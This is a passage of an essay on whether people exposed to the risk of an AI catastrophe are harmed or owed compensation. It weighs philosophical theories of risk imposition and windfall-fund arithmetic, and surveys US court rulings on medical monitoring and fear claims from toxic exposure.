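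Bowen supports this by imagining a person who, if injured, would receive enough compensation to make her indifferent between suffering the injury and avoiding it. The compensation would also cover any anxiety. It would be strange if she still minded the risk of that injury.

Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the desire-based view while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular. *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), a doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge, also concludes that people exposed to unwanted risks are harmed by the exposure alone. A defender could reply to Bowen that some people value safety for its own sake. A woman might hate the thought that her life had once depended on her housemate's luck, even after learning that the housemate had been lucky.

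Bowen allows that some people may value safety for its own sake. But he finds it hard to believe that the housemate, pointing the same gun at two sleepers, harms the one who values safety in this way and not the one who simply wants to stay alive. This is not so strange on a desire-based theory, where the same event often harms one person and not another, as Bowen himself says when he defends the theory against Perry's complaint that some people may like taking risks. His stronger point is that playing roulette with either sleeper is wrong, so this kind of harm can't fully explain why it is wrong.

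The desire theory can be applied fairly well to people who have never heard of AI catastrophe, since we can ask what they would want if someone told them about it. But their answers would differ. A woman of 70 with an incurable cancer might want AI companies to move as fast as possible, in the hope of a new drug, even if that meant a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk would then frustrate none of her desires, so under this theory it would not harm her. Her healthy granddaughter, who has much longer to live, might object strongly to the same risk. A fund that relied on the desire theory could not assume that the risk had harmed everyone, or that it had harmed people equally.

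It would also have to choose a baseline for measuring harm. The Cambridge thesis holds that a person suffers harm only if she is worse off than she was before. The driver was born before anyone was building advanced AI, so his risk has gone up. A child born this year has lived with the risk all her life. If the risk stays the same, she is no worse off than before and on this view has suffered no harm, though she may have more to lose than he does. The definition Bowen uses avoids this result because it compares her life with the one she would have had if AI companies had behaved differently.

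### Closing off safe options

John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argued in 2012 that imposing a risk on someone takes away part of her freedom to shape her own life. He borrows Joseph Raz's idea that people are autonomous only if they have an adequate range of worthwhile options. If someone sets a trap on a footpath, walking there is no longer a safe option, even for a person who takes another route and never learns about the trap. Enough traps would leave her with nowhere safe to walk. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk narrows people's options in the same way, and so sets back their interest in autonomy whether or not it leads to physical harm.

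The footpath is a good example because it is easy to see which option the trap removes. It is much harder to find a removed option in the roulette case. The sleeper wasn't choosing anything, and when she woke up she had all the options she'd had the night before. If the gun had fired, she would have lost all her future choices, but a chance of losing them is not the same as losing them. A 2013 review of Oberdiek's article, published in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objected that talk of risk "limiting" options is doubly metaphorical.

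Bowen adds that babies and people with advanced dementia have no autonomy to set back. On Oberdiek's account, playing Russian roulette with them would not harm them as long as the gun didn't fire. Yet it would plainly be wrong, and lost autonomy can't explain why. This matters for a fund too, because babies are just as exposed to an AI catastrophe as their parents.

Others reject the premise that autonomy requires many options. Serena Olsaretti thinks a choice is voluntary unless someone makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative. Bowen imagines a person who picks one of two doors, unaware that someone has locked the other. She believes both doors are open and takes the one she likes, so her choice is voluntary on Olsaretti's view.

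Rowe objects to Oberdiek's way of measuring risk, which is based on the evidence a reasonable person would have. Suppose an attacker aims a revolver at a man on a bench, reasonably believing that one of its six chambers holds a live bullet, when in fact she has loaded a blank. On her evidence, the man has a one in six chance of dying, but his actual chance is zero. Rowe argues that the risk exists only in her mind, so it can't remove any of his options.

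The AI version of this example is a technology that experts have good reason to fear but that was never going to hurt anyone. On Oberdiek's measure, its developers would still have imposed a risk on the driver. That is hard to accept as a claim about harm, though it may be right about how carelessly they behaved. A fund could at least try to apply Oberdiek's measure, since it depends on evidence that people actually have. But reasonable people with the same evidence about AI give very different probabilities, so the fund would still have to pick one.

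An AI catastrophe also differs from a trap in that it may be impossible to avoid. A person can avoid a dangerous footpath, but the driver can't escape human extinction by moving to another country. Although every option he has is now unsafe, he hasn't completely lost his autonomy. He can still change jobs, get married or move to the coast, just as he could before, and the risk gives him no reason to prefer one of these to another.

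A more plausible loss involves plans whose benefits come much later. If there is a 5 percent chance that a catastrophe kills him before 2060, a pension that begins in 2060 is worth about 5 percent less to him, while a holiday next month is worth almost as much as ever. That gives him some reason to save less and have fun sooner. He can still choose the pension, but he is slightly less likely to benefit from it, so Oberdiek's argument again depends on Finkelstein's claim that a worse chance is already a loss.

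### Adding the risk to the injury

Another of Bowen's arguments applies to every theory that treats risk as a harm. Suppose someone exposes two people to a risk of the same electric shock, and one has a 50 percent chance of receiving it while the other has a 25 percent chance. If the shock does 100 units of harm, and the harm of a risk is its probability times the harm risked, then the first person has suffered 50 units and the second 25, even if neither receives the shock.

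Now suppose that both people receive the shock. Adding the harm of the risk to the harm of the injury gives 150 units for the first person and 125 for the second. But they felt the same shock and have the same burns, so it is hard to believe that one of them is worse off, especially if the shock came from lightning.

Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk when it happens, so each person ends up with 100 units of harm. Bowen replies that, strangely, the same shock would then do less harm to the person who had been in more danger. It would make the first person only 50 units worse off, since he had already lost 50 to the risk, but the second person 75 units worse off. A fund could reasonably deduct an earlier payment from a later one, but that would only adjust the payments. Finkelstein still needs to explain why a genuine harm disappears when a larger one occurs.

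The argument rests on an intuition that the two people end up equally badly off, but Finkelstein shares that intuition and proposed absorption because of it. The argument is the hardest objection for those who hold that risk is a harm, because they cannot answer it by changing their definition of risk or their theory of what makes a life go well.

### A wrong without a harm

The driver might reply that his real complaint is that AI companies are gambling with his life without asking him. Adriana Placani has a similar theory. She argues that deliberately imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it can deny their moral worth, which harms them by setting back their interest in dignity.

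Rowe replies with the blank cartridge example again. The attacker shows the man on the bench just as much contempt when the gun could not have hurt him, so the insult comes from her act and not from any objective risk. Bowen thinks Placani has the explanation backwards. In Bowen's view, imposing the risk is disrespectful because people already have a duty not to do it, so the disrespect can't create that duty. Placani's theory also may not fit AI companies well, because they are trying to build something useful and would much prefer that nobody died, whereas the housemate's game had no purpose beyond the danger.

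Bowen suggests that the housemate violated the sleeper's rights without harming her. On his view, people have a right not to be put in a position where they could *easily* have been harmed. He borrows the philosopher Timothy Williamson's comparison of a ball at the bottom of a hole with one balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither ball has fallen, but a slight breeze would have knocked the second one off. The housemate put the sleeper in a position like the second ball's, where she was unharmed but could easily have been harmed.

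This would give the driver a complaint without requiring him to show a loss, or perhaps even that a catastrophe was likely. A lottery ticket that misses the jackpot by one digit came close to winning, even though the odds against it were millions to one. Similarly, a catastrophe that experts thought unlikely could turn out to have been one bad decision away. But the driver is asking for money, and it isn't obvious how much he should be paid for a violation of his rights that caused him no loss.

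### Fear, precautions and abandoned plans

Now suppose the housemate confesses over breakfast. The sleeper may be terrified, and she may buy a lock, spend nights with friends or move out. Nobody disputes that these are harms. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) rejects the claim that a risk in itself makes someone's life worse, whether by frustrating a preference or by reducing autonomy. She accepts that a risk can have harmful effects, such as distress, and that imposing it is then wrong for that reason, but she thinks this happens only in a narrow range of cases.

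These harms are realized, like the translator's lost salary. If the lock cost $60 and the move $1,500, the sleeper has lost $1,560 and can prove it, even though the gun never fired.

In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. That question covers everything from lost jobs to fake videos. YouGov asked more directly about catastrophe in mid-2025, and around two in five Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. But people can say they are somewhat concerned without being distressed, and these answers don't show how many have lost sleep over AI or seen a doctor about it.

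Worry also depends on news, and news about AI reaches people unevenly. In a 2025 Pew survey of adults in 25 countries, a median of 34 percent had heard or read a lot about AI and 14 percent had heard nothing. About half of adults in Japan and Germany had heard a lot, compared with roughly one in eight in Kenya. Extinction would kill people in Kenya and Germany alike, but the prospect probably frightens many more people in Germany at present.

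Precautions are probably a smaller burden, because few of them would work. A lock helps against a housemate, but the driver can't buy anything that would protect him from a permanent loss of human control. Some people have changed their plans instead. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. The same year, Forbes reported on a student who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared that AI would kill her before she graduated. Both work on AI safety, so we can't infer much from them about how common such decisions are.

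People who stop saving because they expect a catastrophe are worse off for it only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. A man who stops saving at 35 and dies in a catastrophe at 50 has lost nothing by it, and has had the money to spend in the meantime. If he lives to 70 instead, he is poor because he acted on the forecast.

It may also be hard to say who caused a person's fear. An AI company could blame the journalists and campaigners who publicise the risk, but that defence is weak when the head of one such company, Dario Amodei, has himself given a high estimate of the risk. A listener who believes him and becomes frightened is hardly unreasonable.

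Paying for fear would still produce a very different list of recipients from paying for exposure. Suppose the driver isn't worried by the news, while his neighbour spends $3,000 on therapy for panic attacks about AI. Both face the same danger, but only the neighbour has a realized harm. Fear is also easy to exaggerate and hard to check, a problem familiar to courts that hear claims for fear of disease. The therapist's bills would show that the neighbour had spent the money, but not whether he would otherwise have had panic attacks about something else.

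## Can exposed people be owed money if they have not been harmed?

The bus driver may have a claim even if exposure has not harmed him. If a neighbour borrows your car without asking while you are away and returns it undamaged with a full tank, you are no worse off, but you could reasonably ask him to pay for using it. The driver could similarly argue that AI companies wronged him by putting his life at risk without his consent. Or he could argue that, whether or not they wronged him, it is unfair for him to bear part of the risk while they keep the profit.

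### A right not to be put at risk

Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two motorists, Fate and Fortune. Each glances away from the road to read about a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune looks back in time and drives on. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will need a wheelchair for the rest of his life and sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate. The two were equally careless, and only luck explains why Fate owes $5 million and Fortune owes nothing.

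The law normally holds one person liable to another only for causing them harm, and usually requires fault as well. *Liability and risk* (McCarthy, 1996) criticises these conditions and makes liability depend on the risk that one person imposed on the other. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy, 1997) bases this on a right not to have other people impose risks of harm on us.

McCarthy argues that such a right would not forbid everyday acts that slightly endanger others, such as driving to work or lighting a gas stove, because rights are not absolute. If you need a drug to save your life and its owner is away on holiday with plenty to spare, you may take some, but you then owe him for it. Similarly, people may impose a risk if it does enough good to outweigh the burden on those at risk. McCarthy measures that burden as the probability of the harm times its size. A drive in the country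 needs little justification, while exposing someone to high levels of radiation would normally be wrong however much good it did.

On this theory, the bus driver doesn't have to show that companies should stop building advanced AI. Even if the expected benefits justify the risk, the companies owe him something for exposing him to it, as you would owe the owner of the drug.

McCarthy also considers small risks to large numbers of people. In one example, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a one in 100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one in a million chance. McCarthy thinks that if using the pond is wrong, so is using the river, and that the easiest explanation is that the man infringes a right held by each of the million people. An AI company is like the man at the river, because any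 risk it creates falls on everyone.

### Paying for the risk or promising to pay for the harm

McCarthy describes two ways of compensating someone for a risk. If you face a one in ten chance of losing $100, the person responsible can either pay you $10 now or guarantee to pay you $100 if you suffer the loss. The guarantee is also full compensation, because you end up no worse off whether or not the loss happens.

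For most risks McCarthy prefers the guarantee, because it is much cheaper to run. With a one in 10,000 risk, direct payment would require about 10,000 payments for every one that the guarantee requires. The guarantee also works when nobody knows the probability. In ordinary cases his theory leads back to something like existing law, because Fate and Fortune each owed the people around them the same guarantee, but only Fate had to pay.

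A guarantee against human extinction is worthless, so the remaining option is direct payment. McCarthy makes a similar point with the case of Jones, whom hospital scientists accidentally expose to radiation. The exposure slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer, and nobody will know for some time whether she has it. Handfield and Pisciotta use her case to defend McCarthy's theory in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* No sum would make up for the cancer, but she might have accepted the small risk beforehand for a modest payment, so the scientists can compensate her better by paying now.

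Handfield and Pisciotta think the theory survives the objections to treating risk as a harm, because it requires only that imposing a risk be a wrong. Like Oberdiek, they measure the risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have had at the time, so a company could wrong people with a system that later proved harmless.

But they also suggest that the theory could fit existing law if someone imposes a risk only by being careless. That would make the driver's claim harder to win. A company that took every reasonable precaution would owe him nothing, so he would have to argue that building such a system at all is careless while the danger remains.

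### Who should receive the money?

The story of Fate and Fortune is a better argument about who should pay than about who should receive money. It seems fair to charge two equally careless people the same amount, but it doesn't follow that everyone Fortune drove past should be paid.

Handfield and Pisciotta have a rule that separates who owes money from who receives it. Suppose ten people drive, and each imposes on each of the others a 5 percent risk of an injury that would cost $200 to compensate. Each driver owes nine payments of $10, one for every person she endangers. Only injured drivers receive money, and each can receive the full $200. Car insurance does something similar. Baker explains in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents* that it greatly reduces how much luck affects what careless motorists pay. Keating would go further and charge the costs of accidents to the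 activity that regularly produces them, however careful the individual was.

Applied to AI, the rule could require companies to pay for endangering the bus driver, with the money going to the pensioner who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam. Paying the driver instead would need another reason.

The possibility of extinction is at least a reason not to make payment depend entirely on whether harm occurs. A company that causes human extinction will never pay for it, and under a rule that charges only for harm, a company that merely risks extinction owes nothing either, however large the risk.

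### Fear, bargaining and everyday risks

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a man who announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month in fear, and if he left you alone you would get nothing for it. Even a system that paid victims for their fear as well as their injuries would pay nothing to people who were frightened but never attacked. Nozick took this as a reason to prohibit such acts instead of allowing them if the victims are compensated.

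Nozick also worried about who benefits from the exchange. Suppose the driver would accept $1,000 for his exposure and a company would pay up to $5,000 for his permission. Paying him $1,000 leaves him no worse off, but the company keeps all of the $4,000 gain, whereas in a real negotiation he might have got $3,000. Nozick thought the best way to find the right price was to let people bargain. AI companies can't bargain with eight billion people, any one of whom might refuse at any price, so a share of the windfall might be a rough substitute.

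Nozick considered paying everyone at risk fairer in some ways than paying only the injured, but he expected calculating and making so many payments to cost an enormous amount. This is less of a concern for an AI fund that treats everyone as equally exposed to one danger, because it can make equal payments without tracing who endangered whom. He also suggested that a person could benefit from compensation for his own death by selling, while still alive, the right to collect it. That wouldn't work for extinction, because no buyer could expect to collect.

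The philosopher Sune Holm argued in 2016 that McCarthy's theory doesn't escape the objection about everyday life. Even if people may impose small risks, a duty to compensate for every one could again make ordinary activities too burdensome. Holm thinks a right against risk needs a threshold below which a risk infringes nobody's rights. He also thinks the objection looks fatal without a good account of where that threshold lies.

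A fund might not need to know the exact threshold. McCarthy's example of a trivial risk is a one in ten million chance of death from a passing car, and a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is 100,000 times larger. But the expert panel's lowest forecast was a 0.08 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the catastrophe killed only one person in ten, the driver's risk would be about one in 12,500, which is less than an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year. A single company could also say that its share of the danger is tiny. McCarthy's river example is a good reply, since a one in ten million risk to each of eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

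*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* takes a different approach, distinguishing a harm's probability from how far it would depart from the normal course of events. A crash on a quiet road usually means something has gone wrong, while a loaded revolver can fire without anything unusual happening. This distinction would not settle the matter for AI, because experts disagree about whether a catastrophe would be more like the crash or the revolver firing.

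Even if exposing people to risk infringes a right, the infringer may not owe them payment. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* rejects the general rule that whoever infringes a right must compensate its holder, partly because some infringers are blameless. AI companies can't easily claim to be blameless through ignorance, given Dario Amodei's estimate of the danger.

### The Risk Compensation Principle

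Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue from fairness rather than from a right against risk in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a machine far more intelligent than any human, she shares the danger without having taken part in the project or consented to it. Fairness therefore requires, they argue, that she receive a commensurate share of the benefits "if things turn out well".

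Her position is like that of someone whose relative secretly takes her savings and bets them on a horse. If the horse wins, it would be unfair for the relative to return the savings and keep all the winnings.

Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activities, in line with the "probabilistic harm" they incur. The case is especially strong if victims would not be fully compensated after the harm, for example because they are dead or the person responsible has too little money or insurance.

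Extinction meets that condition. A catastrophe that killed one person in ten would too, because the dead could not collect compensation and the companies could not afford it. Even at $100,000 a life, 800 million deaths would come to $80 trillion, sixteen times the $5 trillion profit in the Windfall Clause example. The principle gives less reason to pay people in advance for the risk of losing their jobs to AI, because a fund with enough money can compensate a translator after the job is lost.

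The principle is less demanding than McCarthy's theory. Under it, policymakers should *consider* compensating the girl, but she has no debt to collect. It also leaves the amount open, because a share of the benefits and payment for probabilistic harm can be very different sums. If the danger was small and the benefits are vast, a fair share might be worth far more than her expected loss.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that a careless version of the principle could discourage useful risk-taking, including many experiments and innovations. Suppose a project would earn a company $5 million, bring other people $50 million in benefits and expose them to $10 million in expected harm. Society would gain $45 million. But if the company had to pay for the harm and couldn't charge for the benefits, it would lose $5 million and abandon the project. Society would be better off if the company neither paid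 for the harm nor charged for the benefits, because the project would then go ahead.

The Windfall Clause largely avoids this problem, because companies owe most of the money only after earning enormous profits. For the same reason, it does little to discourage recklessness. A reckless company owes the same amount as a careful one with equal profits, and a company that caused human extinction would owe nothing.

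### Money that reaches only survivors

Unlike fire insurance, which pays out after a fire, a windfall fund can pay for the risk of extinction only if extinction has not happened.

Such a payment can still be full compensation if companies promise it in advance. Suppose the driver faces a 10 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe and values his life at $100,000, so his expected loss is $10,000. A promise of $10,000 is worth only $9,000 to him, because he has a 90 percent chance of being alive to collect it. To cover his expected loss, the promise has to be $11,111, or pL/(1 − p) for a probability of death p and a loss L. At a 1 percent risk, this correction adds only about $10 to a $1,000 payment. At 75 percent, the promise has to be $300,000, three times the value he puts on his life.

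Humanity might also survive without any company making a windfall. If the chance of a windfall given survival is only one in five, the promised payment in the 10 percent case has to be five times larger, or about $55,600. Ten billion such payments would cost roughly $556 trillion, more than twice the world output that the OECD forecasts for 2060. At that level of risk, no windfall fund could fully compensate people for their exposure.

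This calculation works only if people have the promise while they are in danger. If a government first thinks of taxing AI companies after the danger is over, the tax can't have improved anybody's prospects during the danger. Payments from it would have to settle an old debt or share out a gain.

### When the danger has passed

Suppose that by 2045 experts agree that AI no longer threatens human survival. The driver asks for payment for the years when it did.

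According to Vincent, in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, the legal scholar Glen Robinson wanted courts to award damages for wrongful exposure to dangers such as toxic substances, partly to deter companies from creating them. But he wanted courts to award them only while the risk was ongoing, not after everyone knew that it would cause no harm. Vincent would not pay even for a continuing risk, believing that claimants should have to show an actual loss.

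| View | Danger has passed | Danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, direct payment | Pay, because the debt began with the risk | Pay |
| McCarthy, guarantee | Pay nothing to the unharmed | Promise to pay if harm comes |
| Handfield and Pisciotta, charge by risk and pay the injured | Pay nothing to the unharmed | Pay nothing to the unharmed |
| Robinson | Pay nothing | Pay if the exposure is wrongful |
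| Vincent | Pay nothing without a loss | Pay nothing without a loss |
| Bostrom and colleagues | Share the benefits | Consider paying, especially if later payment is impossible |

The best argument for paying the driver is an analogy with insurance. An insurer keeps the premium after a year without a fire because it carried the risk of one. The driver has carried a risk for AI companies without being paid. The companies could reply that an insurer agrees to the risk and sets a price beforehand, while the driver did neither. But if they imposed the risk without asking him, his lack of agreement is hardly a reason to pay him less.

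Suppose the driver's mother lived through the most dangerous years and died of a stroke a month before the fund opened. If exposure created a debt, her estate has a claim to the money. If the payment is a share of the benefits of AI, there is less reason to pay her estate, because she can't enjoy them. A fund that paid only living people would be treating the payments as shares of a gain, even if it called them compensation.

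It may never be possible to say that the danger is over. A windfall fund would receive most of its money when AI is extremely profitable, and AI that profitable may well be powerful enough to be dangerous. Suppose the driver faced a 1 percent chance of dying over the past decade and faces another 0.1 percent over the coming year. If a life is valued at $100,000, his past exposure is worth $1,000 and the coming year's $100. Direct payment would give him $1,100, while Robinson's rule would give him at most $100.

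### Cash or a smaller risk

While people are still exposed, the fund could spend its money on making AI safer instead of paying them. The $488 billion in the Windfall Clause example comes to about $49 each for ten billion people. If everyone values their life at $100,000, safety spending is worth more to them than the cash if it lowers each person's chance of death by more than about 0.05 percentage points. At a more realistic value of $1 million, the threshold is about 0.005 percentage points. Nobody knows whether $488 billion would achieve that, but the required reduction is small compared with risk forecasts of 2 or 10 percent.

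Safety work also costs the same however many people it protects, while cash payments cost more with every claimant. Funding safety work instead of cash payments could therefore leave more money for people such as the translator.

Spending on safety doesn't compensate people for risks they have already been exposed to. Suppose a man endangers his housemate with an unlocked gun and owes her $500 for it. If he spends the $500 on a gun lock, she is safer from then on, but he still owes her for the earlier danger. He also had a duty to make the gun safe at his own expense. AI companies have a similar duty, so spending the exposed people's money on safety would make those people pay for precautions the companies should have taken anyway. Bostrom and colleagues also list AI safety and compensation for risk as separate aims.

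People may also want different things. A farmer who can't afford medicine may prefer $49 now to a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe, but he can't choose if the money is spent on safety.

A windfall fund would also have little or no money when safety work is most useful, before companies build and release dangerous systems. To reduce the risk in those years, companies or governments would have to pay for the work in some other way.

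## What have courts awarded to people exposed but not injured?

Courts have heard claims like the bus driver's for decades, mostly from people who breathed or drank something that might later give them cancer. These people were healthy when they sued, and many would stay healthy. They asked for up to three things: money for the increased risk itself, damages for fear, and the cost of *medical monitoring*, which means regular tests to catch a disease early. American courts are most likely to award monitoring costs, though many refuse even those.

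### Why negligence law requires damage

To win a negligence case, you have to show that the defendant owed you a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused you harm. A careless driver who hits nobody therefore owes nothing. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) traces the harm requirement to the first English negligence cases of the early nineteenth century. French and German law have a similar requirement.

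Judges often defend the rule by pointing to the number of possible claims. In *Baker v. Croda Inc* (2023), Justice Griffiths of the Delaware Supreme Court cited an earlier estimate that tens of millions of Americans may have had contact with substances that could justify some kind of monitoring. About eight billion people could bring claims over the risk of AI catastrophe.

Judges also object that the losses are speculative. Suppose a factory exposes 20 people to a 5 percent risk of a cancer that would do each of them $1 million of damage, and one of them falls ill. Paying everyone $50,000 in advance would cost $1 million, the same as the total damage. But 19 people would be paid for a disease they never got, and the sick person would be $950,000 short. A court that waits can award the whole $1 million to the person who fell ill.

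Healthy claimants may also use up money that sick ones need. Suppose a company has $10 million and owes 20 sick neighbours $400,000 each. It can pay that $8 million in full. If 10,000 healthy neighbours can also claim $5,000 each for tests, the claims total $58 million. If everyone then receives the same percentage of their claim, each sick person gets only about $69,000. Claims from both the sick and the healthy helped bankrupt many asbestos companies, and the trusts that took over their debts had to decide whom to pay first.

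Making exposed people wait until they are ill to sue is fair only if they can still sue then. In Delaware they can, because the time limit starts when symptoms appear, and someone who has sued over one disease can sue again over a different disease from the same exposure. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so this defence of waiting doesn't apply to extinction risk.

### Contaminated wells in New Jersey

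All three kinds of claim came up in *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987). Chemicals from a town's landfill had seeped into the wells of 339 residents, some of whom drank the water for up to six years. The residents then went without running water for 20 months. A jury awarded them nearly $16 million, and the New Jersey Supreme Court eventually decided how much they could keep.

| Claim | Jury's award | New Jersey Supreme Court |
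|---|---|---|
| Life without running water | $5.4 million | Upheld |
| Increased risk of disease | None, because the judge had dismissed the claim | Refused |
| Fear and distress | $2.1 million | Refused |
| Annual medical tests | $8.2 million | Upheld |

The residents' experts testified that their risk of cancer had gone up but couldn't say by how much. The court refused to award damages for an unquantified risk. It left open whether it would award them to a claimant who could show that she would probably get the disease. The driver could cite several published forecasts, but the estimates vary widely, and the expert medians are far below 50 percent.

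The court refused damages for distress on narrower grounds, because a New Jersey statute protects public bodies from most claims for pain and suffering. A private company would not have had that protection.

The residents faced the cost of the tests whether or not any of them turned out to be ill. The award averaged about $24,000 per resident. The court let them have it as a lump sum, which they could spend on things other than tests, but recommended that in future cases a supervised fund pay the bills as they came in.

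### The pipefitter's fear

The US Supreme Court was less generous ten years later, in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley was a pipefitter whose employer had negligently exposed him to asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. His experts put his added risk of death at 1 to 5 percent, similar to some forecasts of the risk from AI. He had no symptoms, but he sued under a federal law for railway workers, seeking damages for his fear of cancer and the cost of check-ups, which he put at $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200.

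Buckley lost both claims. The federal law let an uninjured worker recover damages for fear if he had been in danger of an immediate physical impact, such as a train crash, but the justices decided that breathing dust that might cause a disease decades later did not count. Seven of the nine also refused to award him a lump sum for medical check-ups. They noted that states that allowed claims for monitoring had suggested or imposed special limits on them, while Buckley wanted ordinary cash damages.

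Courts are more willing to compensate fear when it comes with an injury. In 2003 the Supreme Court let railway workers with asbestosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, also recover damages for their fear of cancer. In Delaware, former patients of a dentist with AIDS could not recover negligence damages for their fear because none had caught the disease. California has allowed some healthy people to claim for fear of cancer since 1993, but normally only if they are more likely than not to develop it, so someone frightened by a 10 percent forecast would not meet that test.

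### The false terrorist alerts

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the risk was to people's reputations. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had put misleading alerts in the files of more than 8,000 people, marking them as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court decided that the other 6,300 or so, whose files TransUnion had not shared with businesses, could not recover damages for the alerts because they had suffered no concrete harm.

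The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She would normally be relieved and would not sue. Under the ruling, someone who faces a future harm may ask a federal court to order the defendant to prevent it, but the risk alone does not entitle her to damages. If the bus driver could show that an AI catastrophe was imminent enough, he might in principle seek an order against the company, but he could not collect money for the exposure alone.

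### One gas and three different states

Ethylene oxide is a gas that factories use to sterilise medical equipment and make other chemicals. It causes cancer. People living near plants in Delaware, West Virginia and Colorado have sued over it in recent years without claiming to be ill.

The Delaware claimants faced up to four times the average American's risk of cancer, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. The justices still ruled that increased risk is not an injury until it results in physical disease. They added that if the state wanted to allow monitoring claims, its legislature could design the rules better than a court.

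Lee Ann Sommerville's case fared better in West Virginia, whose courts have allowed monitoring claims since 1999. A federal trial judge dismissed it, reasoning that the TransUnion ruling barred it, but a federal appeals court revived it in August 2025 by two votes to one. Judge Benjamin wrote in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2025) that her injury was the exposure together with the need to pay for tests now, not the chance of cancer.

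Benjamin used an example from a 1984 case. A careless motorcyclist knocks a man down, and doctors order tests for a head injury. The tests find nothing, but they cost a lot, and it seems obvious that the motorcyclist should pay for them.

Chief Judge Diaz dissented, comparing the case to one from some years earlier, in which he had written a ruling against people whose medical records had been stolen from a hospital. They wanted the cost of monitoring their credit accounts for fraud, and they lost because the fraud might never happen. He thought tests for a cancer that might never develop were no different. He has a point about the motorcyclist, whose doctors were checking for an injury he might already have, while Sommerville's would also be looking for a disease that might start years later. But if she needs the tests, she has to pay for them either way.

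The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reads the decision to mean that exposure alone is enough. Diaz did not read it that way, and Benjamin repeatedly linked the exposure to the need for testing. In May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision (*Union Carbide Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Lee Ann Sommerville*, 2026). The appeals court awarded Sommerville no money, and she still had to prove her case.

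Two months after her victory, a Colorado appeals court reached the opposite result. Edward Smith had sued on behalf of people living near a sterilisation plant, excluding anyone with a cancer diagnosis linked to the plant's gas. In *Smith v. Terumo BCT, Inc* (2025), Judge Grove rejected the argument that the cost of medical tests was itself an injury. He held that claimants must show an injury before they can recover the costs that follow from it. Smith also argued that the gas had changed the structure of his body, but the judges found this too vague. On 31 August 2026, the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) declined to hear his appeal, though one justice would have heard it.

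Georgia has not settled whether people who were exposed but not injured can make a company fund monitoring. In September 2024 a fire at the Bio-Lab chemical plant near Atlanta released a toxic plume, and officials ordered more than 17,000 people to evacuate. Residents asked a federal court to make the company fund a monitoring programme, and that court asked the Georgia Supreme Court whether state law allowed this without a present physical injury. In *Bio-Lab, Inc. et al. v. Fannie Tartt et al* (2026), Justice Bethel declined to answer. The federal court must first decide whether the residents have suffered an injury that the law recognises, which could be an invasion of their property, and then whether an order is the right remedy. Fear of future illness is not enough for such an order.

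### How the states divide

About a third of American states allow, or appear to allow, monitoring claims without a present injury. At least as many refuse them, and the rest have no clear rule. This count comes from the American Tort Reform Association's *Gov. Kemp Signs Major Tort Reform Bills in ‘Judicial Hellhole’ Georgia* (2022). The association campaigns against such claims, but supporters of the claims have reported a similar number of states that allow them.

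States that allow medical monitoring claims include Missouri and West Virginia, while those that refuse them include Delaware, Illinois, Michigan, New Hampshire and Oregon. Louisiana's highest court accepted the claims in 1998, but the legislature overturned the decision a year later. New Jersey, where the residents of Jackson won their tests, has since refused monitoring to healthy people in product liability cases.

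The *Amici Curiae Brief of Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, filed by business groups in the Bio-Lab case, argues that most state high courts to consider the question since Buckley have kept the injury requirement. These groups have an interest in saying so, but Grove saw the same trend in recent rulings.

The American Law Institute has moved in the opposite direction. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose "restatements" of the law have no binding force but carry a lot of weight with judges. Its first draft of a monitoring rule, in 2020, would have let a healthy person recover the cost of tests on four conditions:

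- The defendant's wrongful conduct exposed her to a significant risk of serious bodily harm.
- The exposure made monitoring reasonable and necessary to prevent or reduce that harm.
- She had paid for the monitoring, was going to, or would if she could afford it.
- The defendant's liability was not indeterminate.

The wording went through many revisions. Members of the American Law Institute approved the volume that covers monitoring in May 2025 (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2025).

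In *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, Schwartz and Appel (2024) urge courts not to follow the rule. They complain that the Restatement's drafters first described it as the view of a slim majority of courts, although the institute's own generous count found only sixteen states that seemed to accept it. Other surveys found about a dozen. Both are members of the institute and work for a law firm that wrote the business groups' brief in the Bio-Lab case. Their complaint is fair if a restatement should only describe the law, but the institute also lets its drafters recommend a minority rule they think is better.

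### Negligence without harm

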